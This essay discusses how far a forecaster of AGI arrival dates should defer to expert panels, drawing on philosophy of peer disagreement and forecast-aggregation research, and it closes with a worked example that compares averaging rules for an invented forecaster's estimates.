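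### What the evidence supports

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence itself. In the horse-race case, two equally good spectators who disagree about the winner should both suspend judgement. But Kelly has argued that when both people can study a body of evidence, what is reasonable depends on who has evaluated it correctly. Elga calls this the right-reasons view. In its extreme form, someone who has read the evidence correctly needn't move at all when a peer disagrees. In a more modest form, she may move less than halfway. Kelly later argued, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, that both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently count.

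If the evidence points to the early 2030s and Ines has understood it, Kelly's approach lets her stay closer to 75% than to the panel's 30%. If she has misread it, she should move most of the way to the panel, however sincere she is. Equal weight doesn't distinguish these cases, but it would be odd if a forecaster who extrapolated carefully and one who made an arithmetic mistake were equally entitled to their dates just because they were equally far from the panel.

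However, Ines can't apply the rule without knowing whether she is the careful forecaster or the one who slipped. She and a panelist who says 2060 each think they read the evidence correctly. Elga adds that even if she has judged better than her peers, comparing her answers with theirs gives her no evidence of it. Kelly's view also helps most when the evidence clearly favours one answer, which the evidence about AI dates doesn't. METR's report on Anthropic pointed in one direction and OpenAI's report on itself pointed in another, and someone who weighs them correctly would probably end up with a wide distribution anyway.

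Wilson argues in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity* that under Elga's rule, the result can depend on whether you respond to a disagreement before or after other evidence. Simple averaging has this problem. Suppose new evidence doubles the odds that AGI arrives by 2039. If Ines first averages her 75% with the panel's original 20% and then updates, she gets 64%. If she updates both numbers first and then averages them, she gets about 60%. The second order is easier to defend because it applies the new evidence to her estimate and the panel's separately before combining them.

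Many philosophers also reject the equal weight view, so defenders who count them as peers should apparently become less confident in it. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* argues that defenders can't avoid this problem by saying that people who are experts in many areas may be systematically wrong in this one. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) agrees that views which always require giving ground are incoherent when applied to themselves. He defends partly conciliatory views, which recommend giving ground on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. Ines therefore has good philosophical reasons to move towards the panel, but she isn't obliged to go exactly halfway.

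### Strong modesty and the choice of experts

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) defends a stricter rule than Elga's. Lewis argues that in virtually all cases your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally well-placed person. Suppose Adam gives a tree an 80% chance of being an oak. Beatrice, his equal in every relevant way, gives it 40%, and neither has changed the other's mind. An outsider who knows only these two numbers should say 60%, and over thousands of such trees he would do better by averaging than by always siding with Adam. Adam should say 60% too. If he then moves back towards 80% because the leaves look right to him, he counts the leaves twice, since he already considered them when he arrived at 80%.

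Ines would be the panel's 340th voter and would barely affect its median. Under strong modesty, she should therefore adopt the panel's figure as her all-things-considered estimate and keep her 75% as her independent estimate. Lewis follows his own advice on other subjects, including religion. He is an atheist by his own reasoning, but gives theism a 10% chance because some people whose judgement he respects are religious.

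Lewis asks anyone who wants to dismiss a group of experts, "How are you better?" The panel underestimated progress on benchmarks, but that helps Ines only if her own record is better. She can say that the panelists are biased towards slow change, but she may be biased by friends who expect fast change. Even if their bias is worse, they may know enough about economics, chips and company behaviour to forecast better than she does.

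Even if Ines shows that the panel deserves no deference, she still has to consider other groups before returning to her own date. Their median dates range from 2027, for Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman AI researcher, to 2047, for the institute's superforecasters. These forecasts are for different milestones, but the choice of experts could clearly move her date either way. If she rejects the panel because its members don't specialize in AI timelines, strong modesty may require her to defer to forecasters who expect AI sooner than she does.

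Lewis admits that choosing the right group is sometimes hard. In the early 1940s, an outsider who asked whether far more powerful bombs were coming would have heard "no" from most explosives experts and "yes" from the physicists on the Manhattan Project. Specialists can also be self-selected. A reader of Sam Clarke's post on deference gives the example of philosophers of religion, 70% of whom accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. Both problems apply to AI timelines, since the small group that studies them full time might resemble the physicists, who knew something the others didn't, or the philosophers of religion, many of whom held their view before entering the field.

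To tell the difference, Lewis suggests looking at what happens when the groups talk to each other, or when outsiders hear both. METR's researchers changed their minds after working inside Anthropic. That favours the specialists, but Zvi accepted most of the case for faster progress without adopting their date. When no group clearly has the better claim, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer. For an arrival date, that means a wide distribution, as Ord also concludes.

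Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on risks from advanced AI, argues against this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017. In an inadequate equilibrium, everyone responds sensibly to their own incentives, but the result is bad and nobody can fix it alone. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was too tight. In the discussion under *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis reduces Yudkowsky's case to the claims that on many subjects experts have such poor incentives that a reasonable outsider can do better, and that outsiders can reliably identify these subjects.

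The first claim is plausible for AI dates. A trader can profit from correcting a mispriced share, but nobody profits from correcting a survey's median year. AI researchers advance their careers by publishing papers, not by forecasting accurately, and many of them will retire before a forecast of 2050 can be checked. Still, a lack of incentives to be accurate doesn't show that the experts' dates are too late rather than too early, and people who write about imminent AGI also have incentives other than accuracy, including attention.

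The second claim depends on track records, and the two sides disagree about Yudkowsky's. One commenter says that he and his circle have a really strong record. Lewis sees one big success, on AI, and little else. He considers the book's examples weak, partly because Yudkowsky got his argument about the Bank of Japan from a recognised authority. The success on AI is more relevant to Ines than one on monetary policy would be, but taking AI seriously early is different from knowing when it will arrive.

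Lewis compares good contrarians to venture capitalists, who make some large gains although most of their bets fail. Suppose Ines has disagreed with the experts on ten questions that have since resolved, and was right on three. That may be impressive, but she was wrong most of the time. If the same odds apply now, her view should get 30% of the weight and the panel's view 70%, which gives about a 44% chance of AGI by 2039. She might also decide that the question is worth another year of study.

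### Ten published forecasts and two sources

Lewis's case for averaging depends on people having made at least partly separate judgements. The average of ten independent, equally good forecasts has an error about a third as large as a typical individual forecast's. If some forecasters have already deferred to others, averaging reduces the error less, and a reader may not be able to tell that they deferred.

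Suppose ten people publish a probability that AGI will arrive by 2035. Only Kira and Leo have worked out their own answers, 70% and 20%. Seven of the others have read only Kira and repeat her number, and one repeats Leo's. The average of the ten published forecasts is 60%, but the average of the two independent ones is 45%. The 15-point difference exists only because more people repeat Kira's number than Leo's.

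The published forecasts also look more reliable than they are. If each independent forecast has a typical error of 20 points, a reader who believes all ten are independent will expect their average to be off by about 6. It is typically off by about 16, because it is 80% Kira's forecast and 20% Leo's. A plain average of Kira's and Leo's forecasts would be off by about 14.

Double counting causes an even larger error when a reader treats each forecast as a piece of evidence. Suppose she thinks an independent forecast above 50% doubles the odds of an early date and one below 50% halves them. Eight high forecasts and two low ones would multiply the odds by 64, raising a probability of 50% to more than 98%. But these forecasts amount to only one independent high forecast and one independent low one, which cancel out and leave the probability at 50%.

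The duplication in this example is easy to see because the eight copied exactly. In practice people copy in part, which makes it harder to see. In Lewis's version, Adam's estimate is 80%. Beatrice's own estimate is 40%, but she publishes 60% after partly deferring to him. Charlie's own estimate is also 40%. If he averages it with the two published numbers, he counts Adam's estimate one and a half times and gets 60%, although the three independent estimates average about 53%.

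Economists call the extreme case an information cascade, and Anderson and Holt produced cascades in the laboratory. In the usual version of the game, players guess whether an urn contains two-thirds red balls or two-thirds blue ones. Each player privately draws a ball, puts it back, and announces a guess to everyone. If the first two players say red, the third should say red even if she drew blue, since two red draws outweigh her one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so their guesses reveal nothing about what they drew. The first two draws are both misleading one time in nine, and then every later player guesses wrong too, however many there are.

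Forecasts of AI dates are less prone to a complete cascade, because people publish probabilities, and someone whose own evidence points the other way can say 65% instead of 75%. But long chains of deference do form. A commenter on Clarke's post recalls that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain capability. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, some of whom had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, so deference can lead to the right answer, but a dozen people repeating Hassabis's prediction added little evidence for it.

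### Whom people defer to about AI dates

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022), Sam Clarke wrote that he suspected few of the people who state AI timelines had worked them out for themselves, and that everything they knew about the subject might come from the same ten or so people. If so, they would be too confident, because they would keep hearing the same views and mistake them for separate confirmation. Groups of friends could also converge on a date for no good reason.

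Clarke and McCaffary surveyed 91 users of two online forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, and published the results in March 2023 in *Deference on AI timelines*. They asked respondents to name the three people or sources they deferred to most, in order. Respondents could also name themselves, meaning that they relied on their independent impression.

The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a report estimating AI timelines from the computing power used by the human brain and by evolution. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the overall pattern.

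Clarke and McCaffary also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report in one cluster, named after the funder Open Philanthropy. Someone whose three choices were Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano had therefore named perhaps only a little more than one independent view.

The sample was small and self-selected, so the results describe some forum users, not AI researchers or policymakers. The survey had no question about how much weight respondents gave each source, and respondents may have differed on what counted as deferring and what counted as thinking for themselves. One commenter suspected that "myself" was a popular answer partly because it sounds better. Another was surprised by how little respondents relied on Metaculus and on AI Impacts' expert surveys, but thought this was probably good, partly because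 AI experts' answers are often inconsistent.

The people others defer to also defer to one another. Cotra has since written that on AI timelines she defers heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and his organisation, Redwood Research, who have more practical experience with the most capable systems. Greenblatt says he can't fully separate his view from deference, because he formed it by talking to a wide range of people. A reader who gives Cotra's and Greenblatt's views equal weight may therefore be counting Greenblatt's nearly twice.

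### The costs of too little and too much deference

A forecaster who defers too little gives up accuracy she could gain with almost no effort. She will usually be overconfident too, because she reasons as if nobody else could have caught her errors. If Ines gives AGI a 75% chance by 2039 when a fair weighing of everyone's judgement would give it 53%, she may save too little for retirement or turn down a job whose benefits take ten years to arrive. A forecaster who expects AGI late and ignores everyone else can make the opposite mistakes.

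Deferring too much makes a forecaster slow to respond to new evidence. Lewis concedes that a modest person often has to wait for experts to accept new evidence before she can act on it. If Ines adopts the panel's date and discards her own reasoning, she can't judge how much a report like METR's should change that date. She has to wait for the panel's next AGI survey or find someone else to copy. If she kept her own model, she could revise her independent estimate the day the report came out and guess how the panel would respond.

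Deference can also help individuals while harming the group. One commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. Each person in turn announced a mixture of their own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more everyone deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. Yet on all but very long timescales, individual guesses were most accurate when everyone gave about 78% weight to the crowd. In less deferential crowds, each person did best by copying the average and adding no information of their own. The simulation is unpublished and its numbers depend on its assumptions, but the conflict between individual and group accuracy doesn't depend on the exact figure. Pollsters face a similar problem, because adjusting their results towards other polls makes each poll look safer but makes the average of all the polls less accurate.

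Lewis takes seriously the objection that if everyone deferred, nobody would find new evidence or discover that the experts were wrong. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who pursues his own theories as a "worker ant" nudging the profession towards the truth. Sumner says that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy and not his own. Similarly, an AI forecaster can spend years developing the argument for 2032, or for 2100, while planning her own life around an estimate that gives the panel considerable weight. Lewis admits that this may be psychologically hard, and that people who make discoveries may need to be overconfident.

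A group can also suffer from too little deference. If no one updates on anyone's judgement but their own, a forecaster who studies jobs learns what another has found out about chips only through arguments that both have time to read. The group then splits into camps, each with a narrow distribution. However, an outsider can still average the camps' forecasts, while nobody can recover independent estimates that forecasters never published. Forecasters who publish only one number should therefore usually publish their independent estimate.

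### Stating both estimates and their sources

Publishing both estimates is better still. Lewis calls them a "credence by my lights" and a "credence all things considered", and several people who replied to him already used the words "impression" and "belief". One reply distinguishes three estimates: what your model implies, what you believe after allowing for errors in the model, and what you believe after also considering your peers. The second involves no deference to any particular expert.

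Clarke proposes that people also state whom they are deferring to and how. In his sample wordings, one person says that he put his own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and got a median of 2030, but hasn't checked its assumptions. Another says that she simply uses Cotra's date because Cotra seems to have thought about it most. A third admits to having no independent view and no idea whom to trust. Clarke also recommends asking other people how they arrived at their dates.

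These statements rely on people knowing where their views came from, and often they don't. A commenter on Clarke's post points out that when someone you admire gives technical reasons for an early date, you may think the reasons persuaded you when you mostly trusted the person. You also heard the arguments this person chose to mention, and perhaps not the best replies to them. You can check this by asking whether the argument would have moved you as far if a stranger had made it.

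Ines could write, "My own reasoning gives 75% by 2039. If I treat the panel as a peer, I get about 53%. My view of how fast research is speeding up comes almost entirely from METR's November report." A reader who is averaging forecasts should use her 75%. If he has already moved his own date because of METR's report, he should give her forecast less weight than one that didn't rely on the report.

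## Combining one's own estimate with the experts': a worked example

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. Nora, an invented forecaster who has read the panel's full definition and makes the same assumption, gives 2029, 2032 and 2040 for the same probabilities. She weights the two forecasts equally, but there is more than one way to average them. Under three common rules, her new median is 2040 or 2041, but the chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2030 ranges from 12.5% to 21%.

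### Three rules for averaging two curves

F₁(t) is Nora's probability that AGI has arrived by year t, and F₂(t) is the panel's. Q₁(p) and Q₂(p) are the years in which the two curves reach probability p, so Q₁(50%) is 2032. The weight on her own curve is w, between 0 and 1.

| What Nora averages | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Probabilities, at each year | F(t) = w × F₁(t) + (1 − w) × F₂(t) |
| Years, at each probability | Q(p) = w × Q₁(p) + (1 − w) × Q₂(p) |
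| Log-odds, at each year | L(t) = w × L₁(t) + (1 − w) × L₂(t), where L = ln(F / (1 − F)) |

The log-odds rule is the weighted version of the geometric mean of odds. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) treats it and the first rule as members of one family, in which the forecaster transforms the probabilities, takes a weighted average and reverses the transformation.

The calculations here use straight-line interpolation because quartiles don't determine a curve's shape between them. Both curves start at 0% at the end of 2026, pass through their three quartiles (each placed at the end of its year) and reach 100% in 2100.

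Averaging the years is the easiest method. At equal weights, the quartiles are halfway between Nora's and the panel's, at 2034, 2041 and 2052.5. To average probabilities, she reads both curves at the same year. By 2039 hers is at 72% and the panel's at 25%, which average 48%. By 2040 they are at 75% and 27%, which average 51%, so the combined median is about 2040. To average log-odds, she takes the square root of the product of the two odds. For 2032, Nora's odds are 1 to 1 and the panel's 12% is odds of about 0.13 to 1. The result is odds of 0.36 to 1, or a probability of 27%, so the combined curve passes 25% shortly before the end of 2032.

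The table gives the results for weights of 50/50, 80/20 and 20/80. It rounds dates to the nearest year but keeps exact halves.

| Weight on Nora | Averaging | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Chance by end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | (Nora alone) | 2029 | 2032 | 2040 | 33% |
| 80% | Probabilities | 2030 | 2035 | 2052.5 | 28% |
| 80% | Years | 2031 | 2036 | 2045 | 20% |
| 80% | Log-odds | 2030 | 2035 | 2051 | 26% |
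| 50% | Probabilities | 2031 | 2040 | 2060 | 21% |
| 50% | Years | 2034 | 2041 | 2052.5 | 12.5% |
| 50% | Log-odds | 2032 | 2040 | 2059 | 17% |
| 20% | Probabilities | 2035 | 2047 | 2064 | 13% |
| 20% | Years | 2037 | 2046 | 2060 | 9% |
| 20% | Log-odds | 2036 | 2047 | 2063 | 11% |
| 0% | (Panel alone) | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 8% |

Cutting the weight on Nora's own view from 80% to 20% moves her median by 11 or 12 years, while changing the averaging rule moves it by at most a year and a half. At equal weights, averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds give the same median for any two curves, because two log-odds sum to zero exactly when their probabilities sum to 100%.

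Taking the median doesn't give Nora another option, because the median of two numbers is their average, and she would still have to choose between the first two rules. Adamczewski used the median on hundreds of survey answers, and *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds it better calibrated than the mean of probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

### Why the rules give different intervals

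When Nora averages her probabilities with the panel's at equal weights, the middle half of the combined forecast runs from 2031 to 2060. That range spans 29 years, compared with 11 for her own forecast and 26 for the panel's. The combined forecast gives half the probability to AGI arriving about when she expects and half to it arriving about when the panel expects, so it includes each source's uncertainty as well as the disagreement between them.

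Averaging the years gives an interval 18.5 years wide, the average of the two sources' widths of 11 and 26 years. The distance between the two sources doesn't affect this width. If all three of the panel's dates were 20 years later, Nora's combined median would be ten years later, but the interval would still be 18.5 years wide.

This rule can also give a period more probability than either source does. It gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving between 2034 and 2041, while Nora gives 19% and the panel 14%. The effect is stronger when the sources overlap less. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) uses two bell curves, one centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the other on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve with two humps. Averaging their quantiles (the equivalent of Nora's years) at equal weights gives a single hump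 centred on 2, which is four standard deviations from the centre of the first curve and two from the centre of the second.

Averaging log-odds gives similar results to averaging probabilities in the table, but only because the straight lines keep the panel's early probabilities well above zero. By August 2030, Nora's curve is at 30% and the panel's straight line is at 7%. The panel's real curve may start more slowly, so suppose it is at 2%. The average probability is then 16%. Nora's odds are 3 to 7 and the panel's are 1 to 49. Averaging their log-odds gives combined odds equal to the square root of their product, 0.094, which is a probability of about 9%. If the panel said 0.1%, the average probability would still be 15%, but averaging log-odds would give 2%. If the panel said 0%, averaging log-odds would give 0% whatever Nora believed.

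The published quartiles don't give a probability for 2030, so Nora's own guess about the panel's tail would determine the result. She should either find the panel's actual answer for an early year or avoid this rule for early years.

The best choice also depends on what the two sources disagree about. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one expert should be trusted, and it's equally likely to be either, the rules of probability give the plain average of the two probabilities, not the geometric mean of odds. Nora is in roughly this position if she and the panel mainly disagree about whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. If her dates are about right when it does and the panel's are about right when it doesn't, the weight w is her probability that it will.

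Averaging years makes more sense when both forecasters accept the same account of AI progress and differ over a quantity, such as how long a doubling takes. If one thinks it takes six months and the other ten, the truth could easily be eight, so a date between theirs is a natural guess. Most disagreements about AI dates are partly over quantities and partly over which account is right, but the one between forecasters of 2032 and 2050 seems to be mainly about the account.

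### What the theory and the tests support

A forecaster is calibrated if, over many questions, the outcome falls below her lower quartile a quarter of the time, below her median half the time, and so on. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that when calibrated sources don't always agree, averaging their probabilities produces distributions that are too wide. A 50% interval from such an average typically contains the outcome more than half the time.

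If AGI arrived at the end of 2030, that date would fall at 33% on Nora's curve and 8% on the panel's. Over many questions, outcomes fall evenly between 0% and 100% on a calibrated source's curves. The combined curve's percentage is always the average of the sources' percentages, here 21%, and averages of unequal numbers bunch towards the middle. Outcomes therefore fall near the middle of the combined curve more often than they would if it were calibrated.

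The theorem gives Nora a reason to reject the 29-year interval only if she and the panel are calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that forecasts from real sources are often too narrow, which helps explain why averaging probabilities has worked well in practice. In the 2025 forecasting survey, only 65% of the 80% intervals for real-world outcomes contained the result. If AGI forecasts are also too narrow, some widening is a useful correction, though nobody can determine the right amount from a milestone that arrives only once.

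The case for averaging years comes largely from economics. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) prove that the two methods give the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. Nora's two equal-weight curves have the same mean, about 2048, though their medians and intervals differ. Lichtendahl and colleagues also tested both methods on professional forecasts of US growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident.

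Those forecasters repeatedly predict the same few statistics from largely public data, so they probably disagree much less, relative to their own uncertainty, than Nora and the panel do. Later work is also divided. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) warns that averaging the quantiles of forecasts that are too narrow can give a result that is also too narrow. It treats the choice of method as an empirical question and proposes an intermediate rule that averages at an angle across the chart. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) reports that quantile averaging tends to do better in the statistical literature. It also adds a constant to the averaged quantiles to correct a systematic bias, which for Nora would mean moving every date by the same number of years. TU Delft's *Averaging quantiles* teaches the Classical Model, which combines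 expert judgements by averaging the distributions themselves.

A different remedy is to average probabilities and then narrow the result. The beta-transformed pool does this by passing each averaged probability through another curve with two settings, α and β. The averages stay the same when both settings are 1. Setting both to 2 turns an average of x into 3x² − 2x³, which moves Nora's quartiles from 2031, 2040 and 2060 to 2033, 2040 and 2053, close to what she gets by averaging years.

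*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that this method can combine calibrated and uncalibrated sources. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the method to the timing of weather events and estimates its settings from past forecasts with known outcomes. Nora has no such forecasts for AGI, so any setting other than 1 would be her own judgement about how overcautious the average is.

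### Pushing a combined forecast away from 50%

None of the three rules can give a probability higher than both sources' or lower than both. That can be a mistake when the sources know different things. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip come up heads. Each should give a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5. The forecasters report the same numbers in both cases, so nobody can choose between 2/3 and 4/5 without knowing whether they saw the same flip.

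Extremizing means moving a combined probability further from 50%. The usual method raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, which is right for separate flips. For a shared flip, the odds should stay at 2 to 1, so a should be 1.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why plain averages are often too cautious. One reason is random error. If the best estimate is 90%, a mistake can raise someone's answer by at most 10 points but lower it by up to 90, so mistakes pull the mean towards 50%. The median is mostly unaffected. The other reason affects the median too. A forecaster who knows that she lacks relevant information sensibly keeps her estimate closer to 50%, but the group as a whole may have that information. If everyone says 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons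 could be much more confident.

Baron and colleagues used data from the first year of a geopolitical forecasting study with 1,973 participants. On 80 questions with two possible answers, the best extremizing power for the mean forecast was 2.43 among people who rated themselves more expert on the question and 3.08 among the rest. For the median forecast, the best powers were 1.78 and 2.34. Extremizing the more expert group's mean cut its average squared error from 0.187 to 0.148. They chose these powers after seeing the outcomes, so a forecaster who had to choose in advance would probably gain less. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) found that a log-odds formula with one adjustable setting beat several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

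Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied many aggregation methods to geopolitical forecasts in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* and found that plain averaging mainly cancels out random errors and does little to combine different people's information. Extremizing is meant to recover some of that information, but it helps only to the extent that the forecasters have different information.

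In the model that Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar use, the correction depends on λ, the fraction of each forecaster's information that any other forecaster also has. When N forecasters together hold only a small part of the relevant information, the typical correction is roughly N / (1 + (N − 1)λ), on a scale similar to log-odds. For two forecasters, this is 2 if they share no information, 1.33 if they share half and 1.05 if they share 90%.

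Nora and the panelists have read many of the same papers and looked at the same METR charts, so λ is probably high. She does have newer evidence than the panel had, such as METR's report on Anthropic, but she can account for it directly by asking how it would have changed the panel's answer. Also, the powers that worked were fitted to forecasts on questions that stayed open for 56 days on average, and nobody has fitted one to forecasts several decades ahead. Baron and colleagues found other cases in which the best power was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

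Extremizing away from 50% is also arbitrary for a question about a deadline. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that it is more precise to extremize away from a prior probability, which is what people would believe without their particular evidence. Nora's odds for arrival by the end of 2030 are 1 to 2, and the panel's are 1 to 12. If both had started from 50% and their evidence were completely independent, which is unrealistic, multiplying their odds would give 1 to 24, or 4%, which is below even the panel's 8%.

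But if both had started from 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, Nora's evidence would have multiplied the odds by 9.5 and the panel's by about 1.6. Together, the two sets of evidence would raise the probability to 44%, above Nora's own 33%. The same two forecasts therefore support 4% or 44%, depending on the starting probability, which neither source reported.

Even a power of a = 2, applied at every year to Nora's equal-weight average of probabilities, narrows the middle half of the distribution from 29 years to 15 (2034 to 2049). She should keep a at 1 unless she has a specific reason to think that she and the panel relied on different evidence.

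### Choosing the weight

Nora should choose a weight before she sees what date it produces. One way to do it is to ask how large each source's errors are likely to be and how much the two sources' errors have in common. If V₁ and V₂ are the expected squared errors of Nora's median and the panel's, and C is the covariance of the errors (zero if they are unrelated), the weight on her own date that minimises the expected squared error of the averaged date is

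w = (V₂ − C) / (V₁ + V₂ − 2C).

This assumes that neither source is known to err in a particular direction. Strictly, it applies only to averaging years, but it is a reasonable guide for the other rules.

In this example, Nora is exactly as accurate as a typical panelist, and each has a squared error of 1. If the panelists' errors were independent, averaging 339 estimates would reduce the squared error to about 0.003, and Nora's estimate would get negligible weight. But the panelists share evidence and assumptions, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two panelists' errors is 0.3, averaging removes only the part of the error they don't share, and the panel's squared error is about 0.30.

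Nora's weight now depends on how her errors relate to theirs. If they are unrelated, she should give herself 0.30 / 1.30, or 23%. If her errors overlap with each panelist's as much as the panelists' errors overlap with one another's, the formula gives her 1/340, the same weight as any panelist, as strong modesty holds. A correlation halfway between these gives 15%. Using a different method can therefore raise her weight a lot, provided that it is about as accurate as theirs. If she differs from them because she is careless, V₁ rises and her weight falls.

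To justify the 50% she started with, Nora would need errors unrelated to the panel's and a squared error of 0.30, which means a typical miss about 45% smaller than a typical panelist's. If the panelists' errors had a correlation of 0.6, her typical miss would need to be only about 22% smaller. The panel's forecasts of benchmark scores have missed in the same direction more than once, which suggests that the panelists share a large part of their error, but nobody has measured the correlation for arrival dates.

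The Classical Model bases weights on performance, and Nora could do something similar by comparing her scores with the panel's on resolved AI questions that both have answered. Near-term scores have so far differed little between people who expect early dates and people who expect late ones, so she shouldn't change her weight much after one good year. She could reasonably use a range of weights instead of a single number. If she thinks 20% and 50% are both defensible, averaging probabilities puts her median between 2040 and 2047, and she can publish that range.

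### Correcting for overlap

Before averaging, Nora also has to check whether the panel's dates have already influenced her own. Suppose she first arrived at a median of 2030, read the panel's results and moved a tenth of the way, to 2032. Averaging 2032 equally with 2050 gives the panel 55% of the weight. She should go back to 2030, which gives an average of 2040 instead of 2041. If she has forgotten her original date but remembers moving a tenth of the way, she can put 56% on the adjusted date and 44% on the panel's, which also gives 2040.

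Weighting forecasters who share evidence takes more judgement. Suppose Nora wants to add a third forecaster, Oskar, whose median is 2030 and who relied on the same METR report as she did. Weighting the three medians equally gives about 2037, because two of the three are early. If her errors and Oskar's have a correlation of 0.8, the two of them count as 2 / (1 + 0.8), or about 1.1 independent forecasters. If the panel is exactly as accurate as either of them alone and its errors are unrelated to theirs, the pair should get 53% of the weight and the panel 47%, which gives an average of 2040. With equal weights, adding Oskar would have moved the date by several years, although he brought very little new evidence.

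The correlation of 0.8 is a guess, but Nora can ask Oskar what date he would have given without the METR report. If he says 2045, most of his case for 2030 is also part of hers. If he says 2032, their estimates are closer to independent and together deserve more weight.

### Which conclusions depend on the rule

Suppose Nora is considering a costly precaution that is worthwhile only if AGI has more than a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. All three rules put the chance above 15% if she gives her own estimate 80% of the weight, and below 15% if she gives it 20%. At equal weights, the chance is 21% if she averages probabilities, 17% if she averages log-odds, and 12.5% if she averages years, so only the last rules out the precaution. The choice of rule matters only when the weight leaves her near the threshold, so she should spend most of her effort on choosing the weight and then check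 whether a different rule would reverse the decision.

The choice of averaging rule can also affect plans that depend on a late arrival. At equal weights, the date by which AGI is 75% likely is 2060 if she averages probabilities and 2052.5 if she averages years. That difference of seven and a half years is substantial for someone deciding how long a pension has to last. It would not show in her median, the number other people are most likely to quote, because the median is almost the same under both rules.

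Averaging probabilities is the best default for Nora. It preserves the possibility that one side is right, prevents a single near-zero answer from determining the result, and produces a wider range, which is reasonable because the sources are probably overconfident. Someone with evidence that both sources are well calibrated would have good reason to prefer a narrower range.

All these dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which Nora gives a 95% chance and the panel gives 80%. To remove the condition, she should multiply each curve by the probability its source gives, then average the results. The combined curve reaches 50% in 2043 and levels off at 87.5% in 2100. If she averaged the conditional curves first and then multiplied by 87.5%, she would get 2044, because she would ignore the fact that she is both more confident than the panel that AGI will arrive and expects it sooner.
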